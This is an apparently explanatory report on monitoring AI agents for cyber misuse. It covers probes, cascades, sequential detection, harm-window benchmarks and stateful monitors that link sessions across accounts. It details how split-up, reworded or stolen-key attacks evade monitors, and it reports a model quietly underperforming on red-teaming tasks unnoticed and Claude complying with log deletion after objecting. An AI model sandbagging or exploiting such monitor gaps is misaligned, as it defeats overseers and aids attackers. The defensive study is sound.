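Anthropic's Claude Code test doesn't require the model to name the stage of an attack, and its results don't show how early the model stopped. An agent that refused immediately and one that refused after scanning a network could receive the same score. The remark about Sonnet 5 raising concerns earlier is closer to what a provider needs to know, but it describes the model's conversations in general and doesn't measure how far an attack had got. A test could run honest and false versions of the six-step migration and record at which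 step the agent first questioned the user and at which step it stopped.

Such a test would also have to look for agents that hold back without saying so. *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the model did this on safety research tasks such as red-teaming, and that OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it. If an agent did the same with a real attacker, the attack might fail, but the provider would have no refusal to investigate and the attacker could try again with another model.

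## How does a monitor add up evidence within a session, and when does it raise the alarm?

An agent may help with an attack without recognizing it, or withhold help without telling anyone, so a provider also needs a monitor outside the agent. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) describes a monitor by what input it receives, how often it scores, and what it scores.

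A monitor can read either the newest message alone or the whole session so far. Reading only the newest message takes little compute but discards context. Reading the whole session takes much more compute because the monitor rereads the earlier messages each time it scores a new one. In a session of 30 equally long messages, a monitor that rereads the session after every message processes 465 messages' worth of text, compared with 30 for a monitor that reads each message once. Providers can reduce the difference by storing and reusing part of the computation. They can also have one model pick out suspicious quotations from the session and a second model score only those.

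A monitor can raise an alarm only when it scores the session, so scoring less often can delay the alarm. Agents often describe what they are about to do before making a tool call. If the monitor scores that description instead of waiting for the result, it can still stop the call.

The monitor can score either the content of the conversation or the agent's actions. Suppose a user asks for every password on the network and the agent declines. The request is good reason to flag the session if the monitor scores content, but not if it scores actions, because the agent did nothing harmful.

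### Cheap classifiers first

Checking every session with a language model as capable as the agent could double the cost of running the service. A cheaper option is an activation probe, a small classifier that reads the monitored model's activations, the long list of numbers the model computes for each token. The simplest probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results for each token, and averages these totals over all the tokens. The probe adds little computation because the model already computes the activations when it processes the text.

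In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) tested probes that read the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Very long prompts were the main difficulty. A probe that averaged over the whole prompt missed 99% of the attacks hidden in long prompts, because the harmless text diluted the signal. Using the highest-scoring tokens instead finds such attacks, but long harmless prompts then have more chances to cause a false alarm, and one probe of this kind flagged 82% of ordinary long prompts. As a compromise, they selected a probe that averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest average.

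The table compares the selected probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, prompted to act as a classifier.

| Test set | Error counted | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short coding prompts | False alarms | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless short questions about cybersecurity | False alarms | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Harmless conversations about cybersecurity | False alarms | 11.5% | 19.7% |
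| Short attack prompts | Missed attacks | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks hidden in long prompts | Missed attacks | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Conversations that escalate to an attack | Missed attacks | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Attacks that a model disguised as part of a story | Missed attacks | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The probe does about as well as the language model on short attacks and costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. It does worse on conversations that begin harmlessly and escalate, which most resemble an attack carried out in steps. The error rates are for whole conversations, so they don't show at which turn the probe first detected anything.

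These figures also give rough likelihood ratios for an alarm. A short attack is about 130 times as likely to trigger the probe as an ordinary coding prompt, but only about 14 times as likely as a harmless question about cybersecurity. For the conversations, the ratio is about 6. When Kramár and colleagues set the threshold, they weighted a false alarm on ordinary traffic 25 times as heavily as one on a harmless security question. That makes sense for a service with many kinds of users, but security professionals will trigger more of the false alarms.

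A cascade combines a probe with a stronger language model. The probe clears everything that scores below a lower threshold, flags everything above an upper one, and passes the cases in between to the language model. When Kramár and colleagues sent about 8% of cases to the language model, the cascade made fewer errors than either the probe or the language model alone, though with wide margins of uncertainty. Google has since deployed probes against misuse in its Gemini products.

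Anthropic uses a similar design to screen conversations for content about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Its earlier system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), increased the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points and the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a replacement in which a probe screens all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a language model. The final score is a weighted average of the probe's score and the language model's. In a month-long trial that didn't block anyone, the new system flagged 0.05% of real traffic. It used about a fortieth of the compute needed to run a language model classifier on every exchange.

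Cunningham and colleagues report no cyber results. A cyber monitor would probably have trouble matching that flag rate, because many more people need to scan a network for their work than need details of chemical weapons.

Probes may also help with a problem specific to agents, whose actions can be unsafe even when none of the messages sounds harmful. In *Agent Safety From Within*, Jiao and Anderson (2026) built pairs of agent transcripts that differed only in the description of the tool the agent used. One description in each pair left out information the agent needed to use the tool safely. The outputs of three specialized safety models identified the unsafe version no better than chance. But a simple readout of one safety model's activations ranked 94% of the pairs correctly, so the information was present inside the model and didn't reach its answer.

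Jiao and Anderson then trained probes on six sets of agent transcripts. Their best version had an average F1 score of 86.2 out of 100, compared with 62.3 for the best existing safety model. When they tested the probes on a set left out of training, the averages were much closer, at 65.7 and 61.1. A probe may therefore do much worse on an unfamiliar kind of attack than its score on familiar sets suggests.

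### Multiplying the evidence

A single score doesn't show how much suspicion should grow as a session continues. The formula for one piece of evidence extends to several:

odds of an attack after n steps = odds before × LR₁ × LR₂ × … × LRₙ

LR₁ is the likelihood ratio of the first step, LR₂ that of the second, and so on. The table applies this to the six-step session from earlier, in which a user has an agent explore a network and copy a database. The ratios are illustrative and compare attacks with administrators' server work. The odds of an attack before the first step are 1 to 10,000.

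| Step | Ratio | Product so far | Probability of an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. List hosts and services | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.015% |
| 2. Look up known flaws | 2 | 3 | 0.03% |
| 3. List user accounts | 2 | 6 | 0.06% |
| 4. Gather files containing passwords | 4 | 24 | 0.24% |
| 5. Compress a database export | 2 | 48 | 0.48% |
| 6. Copy it to outside storage | 5 | 240 | 2.3% |
| Further request: erase the logs | 50 | 12,000 | 55% |

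After three steps, an attack is six times as likely as at the start, but its probability is still only 0.06%. Even after the user has copied the database, about 42 out of 43 such sessions would be legitimate. The request to erase the logs raises the probability sharply because its ratio is so high. A single action that is rare among legitimate users can outweigh several common ones.

The order of the steps doesn't affect the final product, but it affects how early the evidence arrives. When an intruder covers his tracks last, the strongest evidence comes when it is least useful. If the user had asked to erase the logs at the beginning, the probability would have reached about 11% by step 4.

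The starting odds matter as much as the steps. If they were 1 to 100, perhaps because the monitor had a record of suspicious earlier sessions from the same account, the same six steps would raise the probability to 71%. Evidence can also lower the probability. Restoring the database on the new server and testing the applications, for example, would have ratios below one.

### When to stop and raise the alarm

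During the Second World War, the statistician Abraham Wald developed the sequential probability ratio test, a rule for when to stop collecting evidence of this kind. He designed it for factory inspectors, who wanted to accept or reject a batch after examining as few items as possible.

The test multiplies the likelihood ratios as they arrive and compares the product with two thresholds. Let α be the share of harmless sessions that the monitor may flag, and β the share of attacks that it may miss. The approximate rule is:

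- raise the alarm if the product reaches (1 − β) / α
- treat the session as harmless if the product falls to β / (1 − α)
- otherwise, wait for the next step

If the ratios are right and the steps are independent, no other test with the same error rates needs fewer steps on average. A cascade is similar, but in the uncertain range it calls a stronger model instead of waiting for more evidence.

The table shows when the monitor would raise the alarm in the example session at different false-positive rates, assuming the provider is willing to miss 10% of attacks.

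| Harmless sessions flagged | Product needed | When the alarm comes |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | Step 4, as the agent gathers passwords |
| 1% | 90 | Step 6, as the agent copies the database out |
| 0.1% | 900 | Only after the request to erase the logs |

If the monitor is set to raise a tenth as many false alarms, this alarm comes at the theft itself instead of at the step involving the passwords. At the strictest setting, the monitor would raise no alarm if the thief took the database but never asked to erase the logs.

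Wald's test assumes that a session is either an attack or harmless throughout. Suppose an administrator has the agent do twenty routine steps, each with a ratio of 0.8, and then leaves her desk. Someone else sits down and makes the six requests. The routine steps have reduced the product to about 0.01, so the six requests raise it only to about 2.8, well below every threshold in the table. The test might also have classified the session as harmless and ended before the six requests.

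The British statistician E. S. Page published a method for detecting such changes in 1954. It uses the logarithms of the ratios, so that it can add them instead of multiplying:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + log LR_t)

S_t is the running total after step t, and it starts at zero. Harmless steps have negative logarithms, but the total can't fall below zero, so it is still zero when the administrator leaves. The six requests then raise it to about 5.5, the natural logarithm of 240. The monitor raises the alarm when the total reaches a threshold. This method is called the cumulative sum, or CUSUM.

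Keeping false alarms rare limits how quickly any detector can register a change. According to *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026), Page's cumulative sum approaches this limit as the permitted rate of false alarms gets very low. But it gives no lasting credit for good behavior, so an administrator who has done routine work all day gets the same total for six ambiguous requests as someone who opens a session with them. Sessions with more steps also have more opportunities for a false alarm.

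*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) applies cumulative sums to agents as they run and uses a language model only to check cases that need a closer look. The method detects agents that are failing at their tasks, not attackers.

*SafeDream* (Yan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to deliberate misuse, in which users persuade a model to break its rules over several turns. A classifier gives each turn a risk score between 0 and 1, which the system converts to log-odds. The system then subtracts the average for harmless conversations, so the running total stays near zero in an ordinary chat and rises when the turns are consistently riskier than normal. If the total is high but still below the threshold, the system simulates how the conversation might continue with an attacker and with a harmless user, and raises an early alarm if the two simulations differ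 enough.

On three sets of conversations, the alarm came on average 1.06 to 1.20 turns before the model gave in, with false-positive rates of 6.6% to 8.0%. Five classifiers that judged each turn separately raised the alarm, on average, after the model had given in. Yan and colleagues found that the simulated futures contributed most to earlier alarms, and the cumulative sum to fewer false alarms. The tests used conversations rather than agent sessions, so they don't show how much warning a provider would get of a network intrusion.

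### When the steps are not independent

Multiplying the ratios from separate steps works only if each step provides new information. In a database migration, one step often leads to the next. An administrator who has exported a database for a new server will almost certainly copy it there, and a thief who has exported it will almost certainly copy it somewhere too, so the copying does little to distinguish them. If, as a result, the ratios for steps 5 and 6 were only 1.1 and 1.5, the final product would be about 40 instead of 240, and the probability would be 0.4% instead of 2.3%.

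Counting the same evidence repeatedly can cause much larger errors. In the simulated attacks that Lupinacci and colleagues ran, a single command set off 24 program executions on average. A monitor that treated each execution as independent evidence with a ratio of 1.5 would get a product of about 17,000 from one command. With starting odds of 1 to 10,000, the monitor would calculate a 63% probability of an attack, although the user had done only one slightly suspicious thing. An agent that keeps retrying a failed scan creates the same problem.

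Dependence between requests can also make a monitor underestimate the danger. Administrators often scan a network or ask which company owns it, but someone who does both may not be authorized to use it. The combination could have a high likelihood ratio even if each request alone had a ratio close to one.

The solution is to calculate each ratio given everything that came before. When a user compresses a database, the monitor should compare how often attackers and administrators do this after taking the previous four steps, not how often they do it overall. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) similarly suggests that monitors of language model interactions should look for changes in the distribution of each new observation given the past. But the number of possible histories grows very quickly, and a provider will have seen few real attacks with any particular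 history.

A language model that reads the whole session can, in principle, account for these connections. But its score at step 6 already reflects the first five steps, so adding it to the earlier scores would count the same evidence more than once. *SafeDream* has this problem to some extent because it calculates each risk score from the whole conversation so far and then adds the scores. The total can still be a good alarm, but it isn't a true likelihood ratio, and the proof that Page's method is optimal doesn't strictly apply to it.

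Most of the monitors that Pramod and colleagues tested avoid this by comparing each new score with a threshold instead of adding up the scores. The scores can still be poorly calibrated. With four of the 14 prompts they tried, the language model Gemma 4 gave the highest possible score to 10% to 31% of the harmless sessions, so no threshold could keep the false-positive rate below 10% for those prompts.

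### The harm window

In October 2026, Pramod and colleagues at the University of Oxford published a benchmark that measures whether and when a monitor raises the alarm. It contains about 6,200 transcripts of an agent working with a user and various tools. In some, the user splits a harmful task into several innocent-looking requests, much as in the six-step example. One version of these transcripts mixes in unrelated harmless requests to make the harmful task harder to recognize. Another part of the benchmark covers hijacking, where the harmful instruction comes from a tool's output instead of the user.

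The harmful tasks came from an existing dataset and had three to thirteen requests each, with a median of seven. Gemma 4 wrote the agent's replies and made up the results of its tool calls, so no real system was involved.

The benchmark gives a monitor credit only if its first flag falls inside the harm window. The window opens when the agent first commits to an action that is harmful in itself, and closes with the tool call that accomplishes the attacker's goal. In one transcript of 72 messages, the agent drafts an email at message 14 to trick employees into giving up their passwords. The window opens at message 25, when the agent commits to sending the email. The agent then collects the passwords, logs in as an employee, and at message 68 sends the company's financial data to the attacker, which closes the window. The monitor gets no credit if its first flag comes at message 14, before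 the window opens, or at message 71, after it closes.

The median window for the split-up tasks was ten messages. The goal is to maximize the share of attacks in which the monitor's first flag falls inside the window, while flagging no more than 10% of harmless sessions.

Pramod and colleagues tested 17 configurations: 14 prompts for general-purpose models and three versions of specialized safety models. The table shows four of the prompts as run on Gemma 4. "Best threshold" means the one that gave the best result on the test sessions. A fixed threshold was chosen beforehand on separate harmless sessions, as a provider would have to do.

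| What the monitor reads and judges | Attacks flagged | First flag in window, best threshold | First flag in window, fixed threshold | First flag too early, fixed threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newest agent message; the agent's action | 78% | 33% | 33% | 44% |
| Whole session; the intent of the tasks | 96% | 17% | 4% | 89% |
| Whole session; the agent's action | 94% | 43% | 21% | 74% |
| Suspicious quotations; the agent's conduct | 93% | 50% | 38% | 52% |

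Most of the monitors that could keep to the 10% limit flagged 78% to 96% of the split-up attacks. But the monitors in the paper's main results raised their first flag inside the window in only 14% to 50% of attacks, and the worst of the other monitors did so in 6%. Nearly all the mistimed flags were too early. With fixed thresholds, at most 3% of attacks got their first flag after the window closed.

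Some flags counted as too early only because the window can open only on a message from the agent. The monitor that judged the intent of the tasks often flagged the user's request, one message before the agent agreed to it. Ignoring its scores for messages that didn't come from the agent raised its best result from 17% to 41%. Opening the window four messages earlier improved five monitors by 14 to 27 percentage points. This means many of the remaining flags were off by more than a few messages.

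Judging the agent's action also worked better for detecting hijacking. Given the whole session, the monitor that judged the tasks barely beat chance, because the malicious instruction was present whether or not the agent obeyed it. The monitor that judged the agent's action raised its first flag inside the window in 95% of cases. The timing is easier here, since the window is only about two messages long and opens as soon as the agent obeys.

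### The refusal test and the limits of the benchmark

Pramod and colleagues tested whether the monitors were reacting to what the agent did or to how the conversation sounded. They copied each harmful transcript up to a certain point and ended the copy with the agent refusing. When the agent refused the first harmful step, most models that judged the agent's action still flagged 28% to 48% of the copies. They nearly always did so because of something before the refusal.

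The monitor that judged the intent of the tasks also reacted to the refusal itself, giving it an average suspicion score of 8.0 to 9.3 out of 10 on most models. When an agent says it is stopping because the requests look like fraud, that statement is evidence that the user may be committing fraud.

These flags are mistakes if the monitor is supposed to stop the agent from doing harm, since the agent had already stopped. But the user in every one of these transcripts is an attacker, so a monitor that is supposed to find attackers is right to flag them. In the Mexican case, Claude objected to deleting logs and the attacker carried on until Claude complied, so a flag at the moment of the objection would have been useful. Pramod and colleagues acknowledge that the harmful request is grounds for suspicion, but point out that flagging refused requests takes time that reviewers could spend on attacks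 in progress.

The benchmark's main weakness is that it is synthetic. Gemma had access to the attacker's goal when it wrote the agent's replies, so it sometimes made the agent act on the goal too soon, and it may have left other clues that real sessions wouldn't contain. To check for this, the researchers regenerated 50 harmful transcripts without giving Gemma the goal. One monitor flagged 40 of them, compared with 42 of the originals, which suggests that it wasn't relying heavily on such clues.

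Language models also labeled the point where the window opens. Claude Opus 5 did this for the split-up attacks, and a second model from another company picked the same message in 27 of 40 transcripts. The differences were mainly about whether an action was harmful at all. Some flags counted as early could therefore be on time under another reasonable reading of the same session.

The 10% limit on false alarms is also high. If a monitor catches 95% of attacks at that rate, a flag has a likelihood ratio of 9.5, which raises the probability of an attack from 1 in 10,000 to only about 1 in 1,000. When the researchers considered a stricter limit of 2% for three monitors on two kinds of attack, only one of the six combinations had a threshold that met it. They didn't test probes, so it isn't known whether a probe would time its alarms better.

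### Is a flag on preparation an error?

Pramod and colleagues examined 21 of the early flags, seven from each of three monitors. Two were on steps that were already harmful, so the label was slightly late, and one was unjustified. The other 18 were on preparation, such as drafting a deceptive email, searching for a target's credentials or building a profile of a private individual.

The benchmark counts these 18 flags as errors because its labeling instructions exclude research in public sources, setting up neutral tools, and unsent drafts. This is sensible if a flag ends the session. Blocking an agent at its first ambiguous step would interrupt a lot of legitimate work, and a draft in a private folder hasn't hurt anyone. The researchers conclude that the number of early flags overstates how poorly calibrated the monitors are.

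Early warning, however, is supposed to catch preparation. In the six-step example, the harm window would probably open at step 4, when the agent gathers passwords that the user has no right to. An alarm at step 1 would score nothing, although it would give the provider the most time to respond. *SafeDream* does the opposite and scores an alarm higher the longer it comes before the model complies. A monitor that flagged every conversation at the first message would therefore get the highest possible timing score, and only its false-positive rate would show that it was useless.

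The same disagreement affects how developers train classifiers. Suppose two conversations begin identically, but only one turns harmful. Ordinary training would teach a classifier to give the shared beginning a 50% probability of harm. Cunningham and colleagues consider this wrong because the beginning is harmless, so they changed the training to let the classifier score it as harmless. That is the right choice for a system that blocks answers, but 50% was the correct forecast because one of the two conversations turned harmful. A classifier trained their way therefore ignores some of the evidence that an early-warning system needs.

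Whether the agent has begun to do harm is a separate question from how likely the session is to belong to an attack. The harm window is a good test of the first, and multiplying the likelihood ratios estimates that likelihood. A provider could use both, monitoring the session more closely after a flag on preparation and stopping the agent after a flag inside the window. The benchmark's timing score counts only the first flag at a single threshold, so it doesn't measure how well this combination would work. But the researchers stored the monitors' score for every message, so someone could test it on the same sessions.

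The benchmark can't show how many of the 18 flags were good early warnings. That depends on how often the monitor would flag legitimate users who take the same preparatory steps. The benchmark's harmless sessions are ordinary multi-step tasks, rather than administrators scanning networks or security staff writing fake phishing emails to train colleagues. A monitor could flag every network scan and still have a low false-positive rate on these sessions, because few of them would contain one.

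## What can be detected when an attack is spread over many sessions and accounts?

Suppose the six requests in the database example came from six different accounts. Their likelihood ratios still multiply to 240, but a monitor that starts afresh with each session never combines them. The most suspicious request, copying the database to outside storage, has a ratio of 5. Alone, it raises the probability of an attack from 0.01% to only 0.05%, which is below any sensible threshold for an alert.

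Models also have less evidence of an attack when it is split across sessions. In *Magnet*, Isak and Dressman (2026) tried two harmful tasks on nine models. The attempts succeeded 18.7% of the time when the whole task came in one request, and 37.4% of the time when each part went to a new session. Models also refused less often in the separate sessions, so a monitor that treats refusals as evidence would have had fewer to use.

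To catch an attack spread over many sessions and accounts, a provider needs a stateful monitor, which stores information from earlier sessions and uses it to assess new ones. The provider has to decide what the monitor should store and how it should identify sessions that belong to the same attack.

### Many sessions in one account

If the attacker uses only one account, the provider already knows which sessions to compare. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) tested a simple memory for this case. It kept up to 30 of the requests that looked most suspicious from a user's history of 10 to 400, and a classifier judged them together. This raised a large classifier's score from 0.71 to 0.86 and a small one's from 0.76 to 0.79, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A memory of the most recent requests worked less well, because a busy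 user's newer requests push out the older evidence. Even with the better memory, false alarms rose considerably when harmful requests made up only a small part of an attacker's history. The requests in this test were questions about hazardous subjects, not tasks for an agent.

Isak and Dressman's monitor remembers what the user has obtained instead of what he asked for. Experts first list the components of each type of attack. For phishing, these might be a form that captures passwords, a deceptive email and instructions for hosting the page. After each session, a language model reads the assistant's output and marks each component as supplied (1) or not (0). The monitor then combines the sessions with a logical OR, so a component stays on the user's list once he has it:

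| | Password form | Email | Hosting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Session 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Session 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Session 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| User's list | 1 | 1 | 0 |

This user has two of the three components. The monitor flags him once his list contains a set fraction of the components of any one attack. A component he gets twice counts only once, which avoids the double counting that can distort the result when a monitor multiplies likelihood ratios.

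In a test with 336 scenarios, this monitor caught 75.0% of the attacks, while a monitor that judged each session separately caught 44.6%. About 95% of its flags were correct, almost the same as for the session-by-session monitor. A third monitor, which picked out a user's 20 most suspicious messages and judged them together, caught 72.0%. Most of the improvement therefore came from looking across sessions rather than from the choice of memory.

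The list covers only attacks whose components an expert has written down, and the test included only phishing and firebombs. Components are also never removed once recorded, so somebody who trains a company's staff to recognize phishing will sooner or later collect every component on the phishing list. The test probably included few people like this, because its harmless sessions were ordinary ChatGPT conversations and failed attack attempts.

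### Does it help to read everything?

A provider could instead give a language model all of a user's sessions at once. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) compared this with two alternatives, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 for all three. The benchmark has 26 attacks and 28 harmless scenarios, each spread over at most a few dozen sessions. Half of the harmless scenarios resemble attacks; for example, a long series of routine approvals ends with one more request. In a second version of the attacks, another model reworded the sessions so that fewer looked suspicious on their own.

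| What the model reads | Original attacks caught | Reworded attacks caught | False alarms on look-alikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each session separately | 26 of 26 | 14 of 26 | 9 of 14 |
| All sessions in order | 23 of 26 | 13 of 26 | 7 of 14 |
| A ranked memory with up to 50 entries | 25 of 26 | 19 of 26 | 3 of 14 |

The model detected the reworded attacks no better when it read all the sessions together than when it read each one separately, although the text never filled more than 15% of its context window. Azarafrooz concludes that the harmless material hid the signs of an attack, and that a small memory helps by leaving this material out.

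The second part of that conclusion is doubtful. No attack scenario had more than 40 messages, so a memory with 50 entries could have held them all if each message took up one entry. The ranking may have helped by merging similar messages or by putting the suspicious ones first. The model also received different instructions when it read the memory. With so few scenarios, chance could also explain part of the differences, and Azarafrooz describes the figures as directional.

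The benchmark also makes the provider's job easier than it would be in practice. The related sessions in each scenario are already grouped, so the provider doesn't have to find them among millions of others. The model gives one verdict on the whole group, so the results don't show how early it could have detected the attack.

### Finding related sessions across accounts

When an attacker uses several accounts, the provider has to find the related sessions before it can judge them. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built a monitor that does this while the agents are working. It handles each new request as follows:

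1. A standard monitor reads the current session and gives it a suspicion score between 0 and 1.
2. An embedding model converts the session's text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
3. The monitor compares this list with the center of each existing cluster of sessions. It adds the session to the closest cluster, or starts a new cluster if none is close enough.
4. It stores the text and its score in the cluster, leaving out duplicates.
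5. If the new request or the cluster looks suspicious enough, a language model reads the request together with the cluster's most suspicious texts, which may come from other accounts. It then allows or refuses the request.

The routing rule in step 3 is:

choose the cluster j with the highest e · c_j, but start a new cluster if e · c_j < τ

Here e is the embedding of the current session, c_j is the center of cluster j, and the dot product e · c_j measures how similar they are. The threshold τ determines how similar a session must be to join a cluster. A threshold that is too low groups unrelated users together, and one that is too high splits a single attack across several clusters.

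In step 5, the monitor adds up the highest scores in the cluster. As a made-up example, suppose it adds the top five and calls the language model when the total is more than 1.8. If each of the six requests in the database example scored 0.4, none would attract attention alone, but the top five would add up to 2.0. This works only if the requests are put in the same cluster. They might be, because they would probably mention the same company, machines or database. Brown and colleagues found that the parts of an attack tend to share such features because they serve the same goal.

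The routing rule takes little computation because the monitor compares a new session with clusters instead of with every earlier session. With a million stored sessions in 1,000 clusters, each request would need 1,000 comparisons. Comparing it with every stored session would take a million, and regrouping all the sessions from scratch would take about 500 billion. The language model in step 5 takes far more computation than the comparisons, but the monitor rarely calls it. For about 99% of requests, the response took hardly any longer than with the standard monitor.

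### How well the stateful monitor works

To test the monitor, Brown and colleagues built an attack program that solves hacking exercises. The program uses an open-weight model (one anyone can download and run) to direct several GPT-5.2 agents, each of which sees only a small part of the exercise. A standard monitor caught this program about a fifth as often as it caught earlier attack programs.

The researchers mixed 50 such attacks into recorded coding and web-browsing sessions and repeated the test five times with different harmless sessions. The standard and stateful monitors both used GPT-4.1 mini, so the difference in their results can't be due to one having a better model. An attack counted as caught if the monitor refused any harmful request in it, and a harmless conversation counted as a false alarm if the monitor refused anything in it.

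| Harmless conversations per attack conversation | Monitor | Attacks caught | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Stateful | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Stateful | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Standard | 85.0% | 9.01% |
| 100 | Stateful | 85.0% | 4.30% |

With 100 harmless conversations for each attack conversation, the stateful monitor caught about 11 percentage points more of the attacks at the same false-positive rate. When set to catch 85.0% of them, it raised fewer than half as many false alarms.

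It also detected attacks sooner. At the setting with 85.0% recall, the measured time to detection was 25.4 harmful steps, compared with 37.2 for a standard monitor that caught 68.3% of the attacks. The researchers describe this as catching attacks about 30% earlier. Some of that improvement probably comes from missing fewer attacks, because the measure counts a missed attack as if the alarm had come at the end.

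The standard monitor typically raised the alarm only after the program had carried out essentially the whole exploit. It caught an earlier type of attack, which stayed within one session, at about the point of gaining access. Brown and colleagues report that the stateful monitor flags misuse "before it reaches the most harmful stages". This is useful for preventing irreversible damage, but an alarm after about 25 harmful steps could well come after the attacker has gained access.

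The advantage shrinks as the amount of harmless traffic grows. One likely reason is that a large cluster is more likely to contain a few high scores by chance, so the sum of its top scores rises even if everyone in it is harmless. The provider then has to raise the threshold, which makes a small group of attackers harder to detect. On a real service, attacks probably make up far less than one conversation in a hundred, so the advantage could be smaller than in the table.

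The test traffic may also have made the task too easy. Brown and colleagues treated every hacking exercise as forbidden, and their harmless sessions were mostly ordinary programming and browsing, so a monitor could do well by separating security work from other work. It would be harder to classify a penetration-testing firm whose five employees each use an agent to test the same client's network. Their requests would form a cluster much like that of an attack, and the monitor wouldn't have access to the contract that authorizes the work.

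In some ways, though, real attackers may be easier to catch than the test program. Anthropic describes a Chinese-speaking group, GTG-10007, that targeted roughly 50 organizations and saved its target lists, stolen credentials and standing instructions so that each session could resume where the last one stopped. If an agent loads these records, the current session contains much of the campaign's history, and even a monitor that keeps no record of earlier sessions has a good chance of recognizing the attack.

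The researchers also had six people who knew exactly how the monitor worked spend two months attacking it. The testers found that related requests could end up in neighboring clusters, and that ambiguous material could stay in a cluster's memory too long and cause false alarms. The final version therefore checks a group of related clusters and considers only the most suspicious texts. It caught 82% of the 644 sessions in which testers tried to manipulate the model that reads across accounts.

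To the researchers' surprise, the monitor also helped catch ordinary jailbreaks, because the people who write them reuse variants of the same prompt, even when they switch accounts. It flagged harmful requests more often as related material accumulated in other sessions, but within a single conversation, the flagging rate stopped rising after the first few thousand words.

### Ordinary users also move in groups

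A cluster of similar requests is suspicious only if harmless users rarely produce one like it. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, studied this problem for a different kind of misuse, in which someone uses many accounts to collect a model's answers and train a copy on them. Khilar mixed simulated campaigns into real chat logs and looked for groups of accounts with unusually similar requests.

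Harmless users often act in coordinated ways. A homework deadline can send hundreds of students to the same problems, and a company's scripts may send nearly identical prompts from several accounts. A campaign gets noticed only if it looks more unusual than every group of harmless users in the same week. Khilar simulated harmless customers who used 3 or 10 accounts to test the model on a standard set of math questions. They set off one detector in about 80% of weeks, as often as the people who were copying the model.

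None of the detectors was usable when the campaign made up 2.5% or less of accounts. In one set of tests, the detector failed because it no longer picked out the right accounts. If it had scored the campaign's accounts as a group, they would still have exceeded the alarm threshold.

That search is much easier if the provider has already identified some of the accounts. Given 30% of a campaign's accounts, Khilar's method recovered 96% to 100% of them, although it was also given the campaign's size, which made the task easier. These figures don't apply directly to cyberattacks, whose requests may be more distinctive than those of someone copying a model, but they suggest that a stateful monitor could be more useful for extending an investigation than for starting one. Anthropic's investigators similarly pieced together GTG-1002 from separate sessions.

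### What the provider still can't see

Even a monitor with a complete record of past sessions covers only one company's service. In Brown and colleagues' test, the model that had the whole plan was the open-weight one, which the monitor did not cover. If the attacker also does part of the work with a rival company's model, the first company may see too little of the attack to connect anything.

Stolen API keys cause a different problem. An API key is a secret code that lets a customer's software use a model at the customer's expense. According to Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse, a stolen key also hides an attacker, because the provider attributes his activity to the key's owner. One hacktivist used only stolen keys in a month-long campaign against European political parties, media organizations and think tanks, and got into at least 14 of his 42 targets. Criminals linked to the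 ShinyHunters group used another stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organizations. In both cases, the keys came from customers' systems, not from Anthropic's.

A monitor that judges accounts by their history would judge a thief with a stolen key by the owner's history. A retailer that has spent a year using its key to answer customers' questions looks very safe, so the thief would too. But a sudden series of network scans from that key would be strong evidence that someone else was using it. A monitor that looks for changes in behavior, using a method such as Page's cumulative sum, could detect this. The change would be harder to detect if the key belonged to a software company whose staff already do all kinds of technical work.

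According to Anthropic, thieves also sell stolen keys through brokers to fraudulent resellers, who replace each key when it runs out. An account therefore doesn't reliably identify one person, because several people may use the same key and one person may use several keys. Blocking the account also cuts off the paying customer whose key was stolen.

Brown and colleagues' monitor should work better against attacks that use stolen keys, because it groups sessions by content regardless of who owns the account. But their tests didn't include any such attacks.

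Isak and Dressman suggest linking accounts by things that are harder to change than a user name, such as payment details, devices and IP addresses. Payment details help little when the victim pays the bill. IP addresses can also be misleading, since everyone in an office or student residence may share one.

### Sharing between companies

AI companies could see more of a campaign if they combined what they know. Their main channel for this is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported nonprofit. Its members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to testimony by its executive director, Meserole (2026). In March 2025 they signed an agreement to voluntarily share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, according to the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*.

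The agreement may not fit the misuse of models well. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* defines threats as attempts to gain unauthorized access to frontier AI models or to manipulate them. This clearly covers stealing a key or jailbreaking a model, but it is less clear whether it covers opening an ordinary account and having the agent scan a water utility. The members have shared jailbreaks and information on security vulnerabilities, among other things, and may also share details of possible attackers.

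*AI Security Priorities* (2026) proposes a dedicated, permanent organization for sharing warnings about attacks, modeled on the information sharing and analysis centers that companies in other industries use. The US government's AI Action Plan includes such a center for AI. *AI Integrity* (2026) points out that the plan covers critical infrastructure that uses AI but not the companies that develop the most advanced models, and recommends including them. The Frontier Model Forum (2026) says companies need clearer frameworks and protections before they can share information responsibly.

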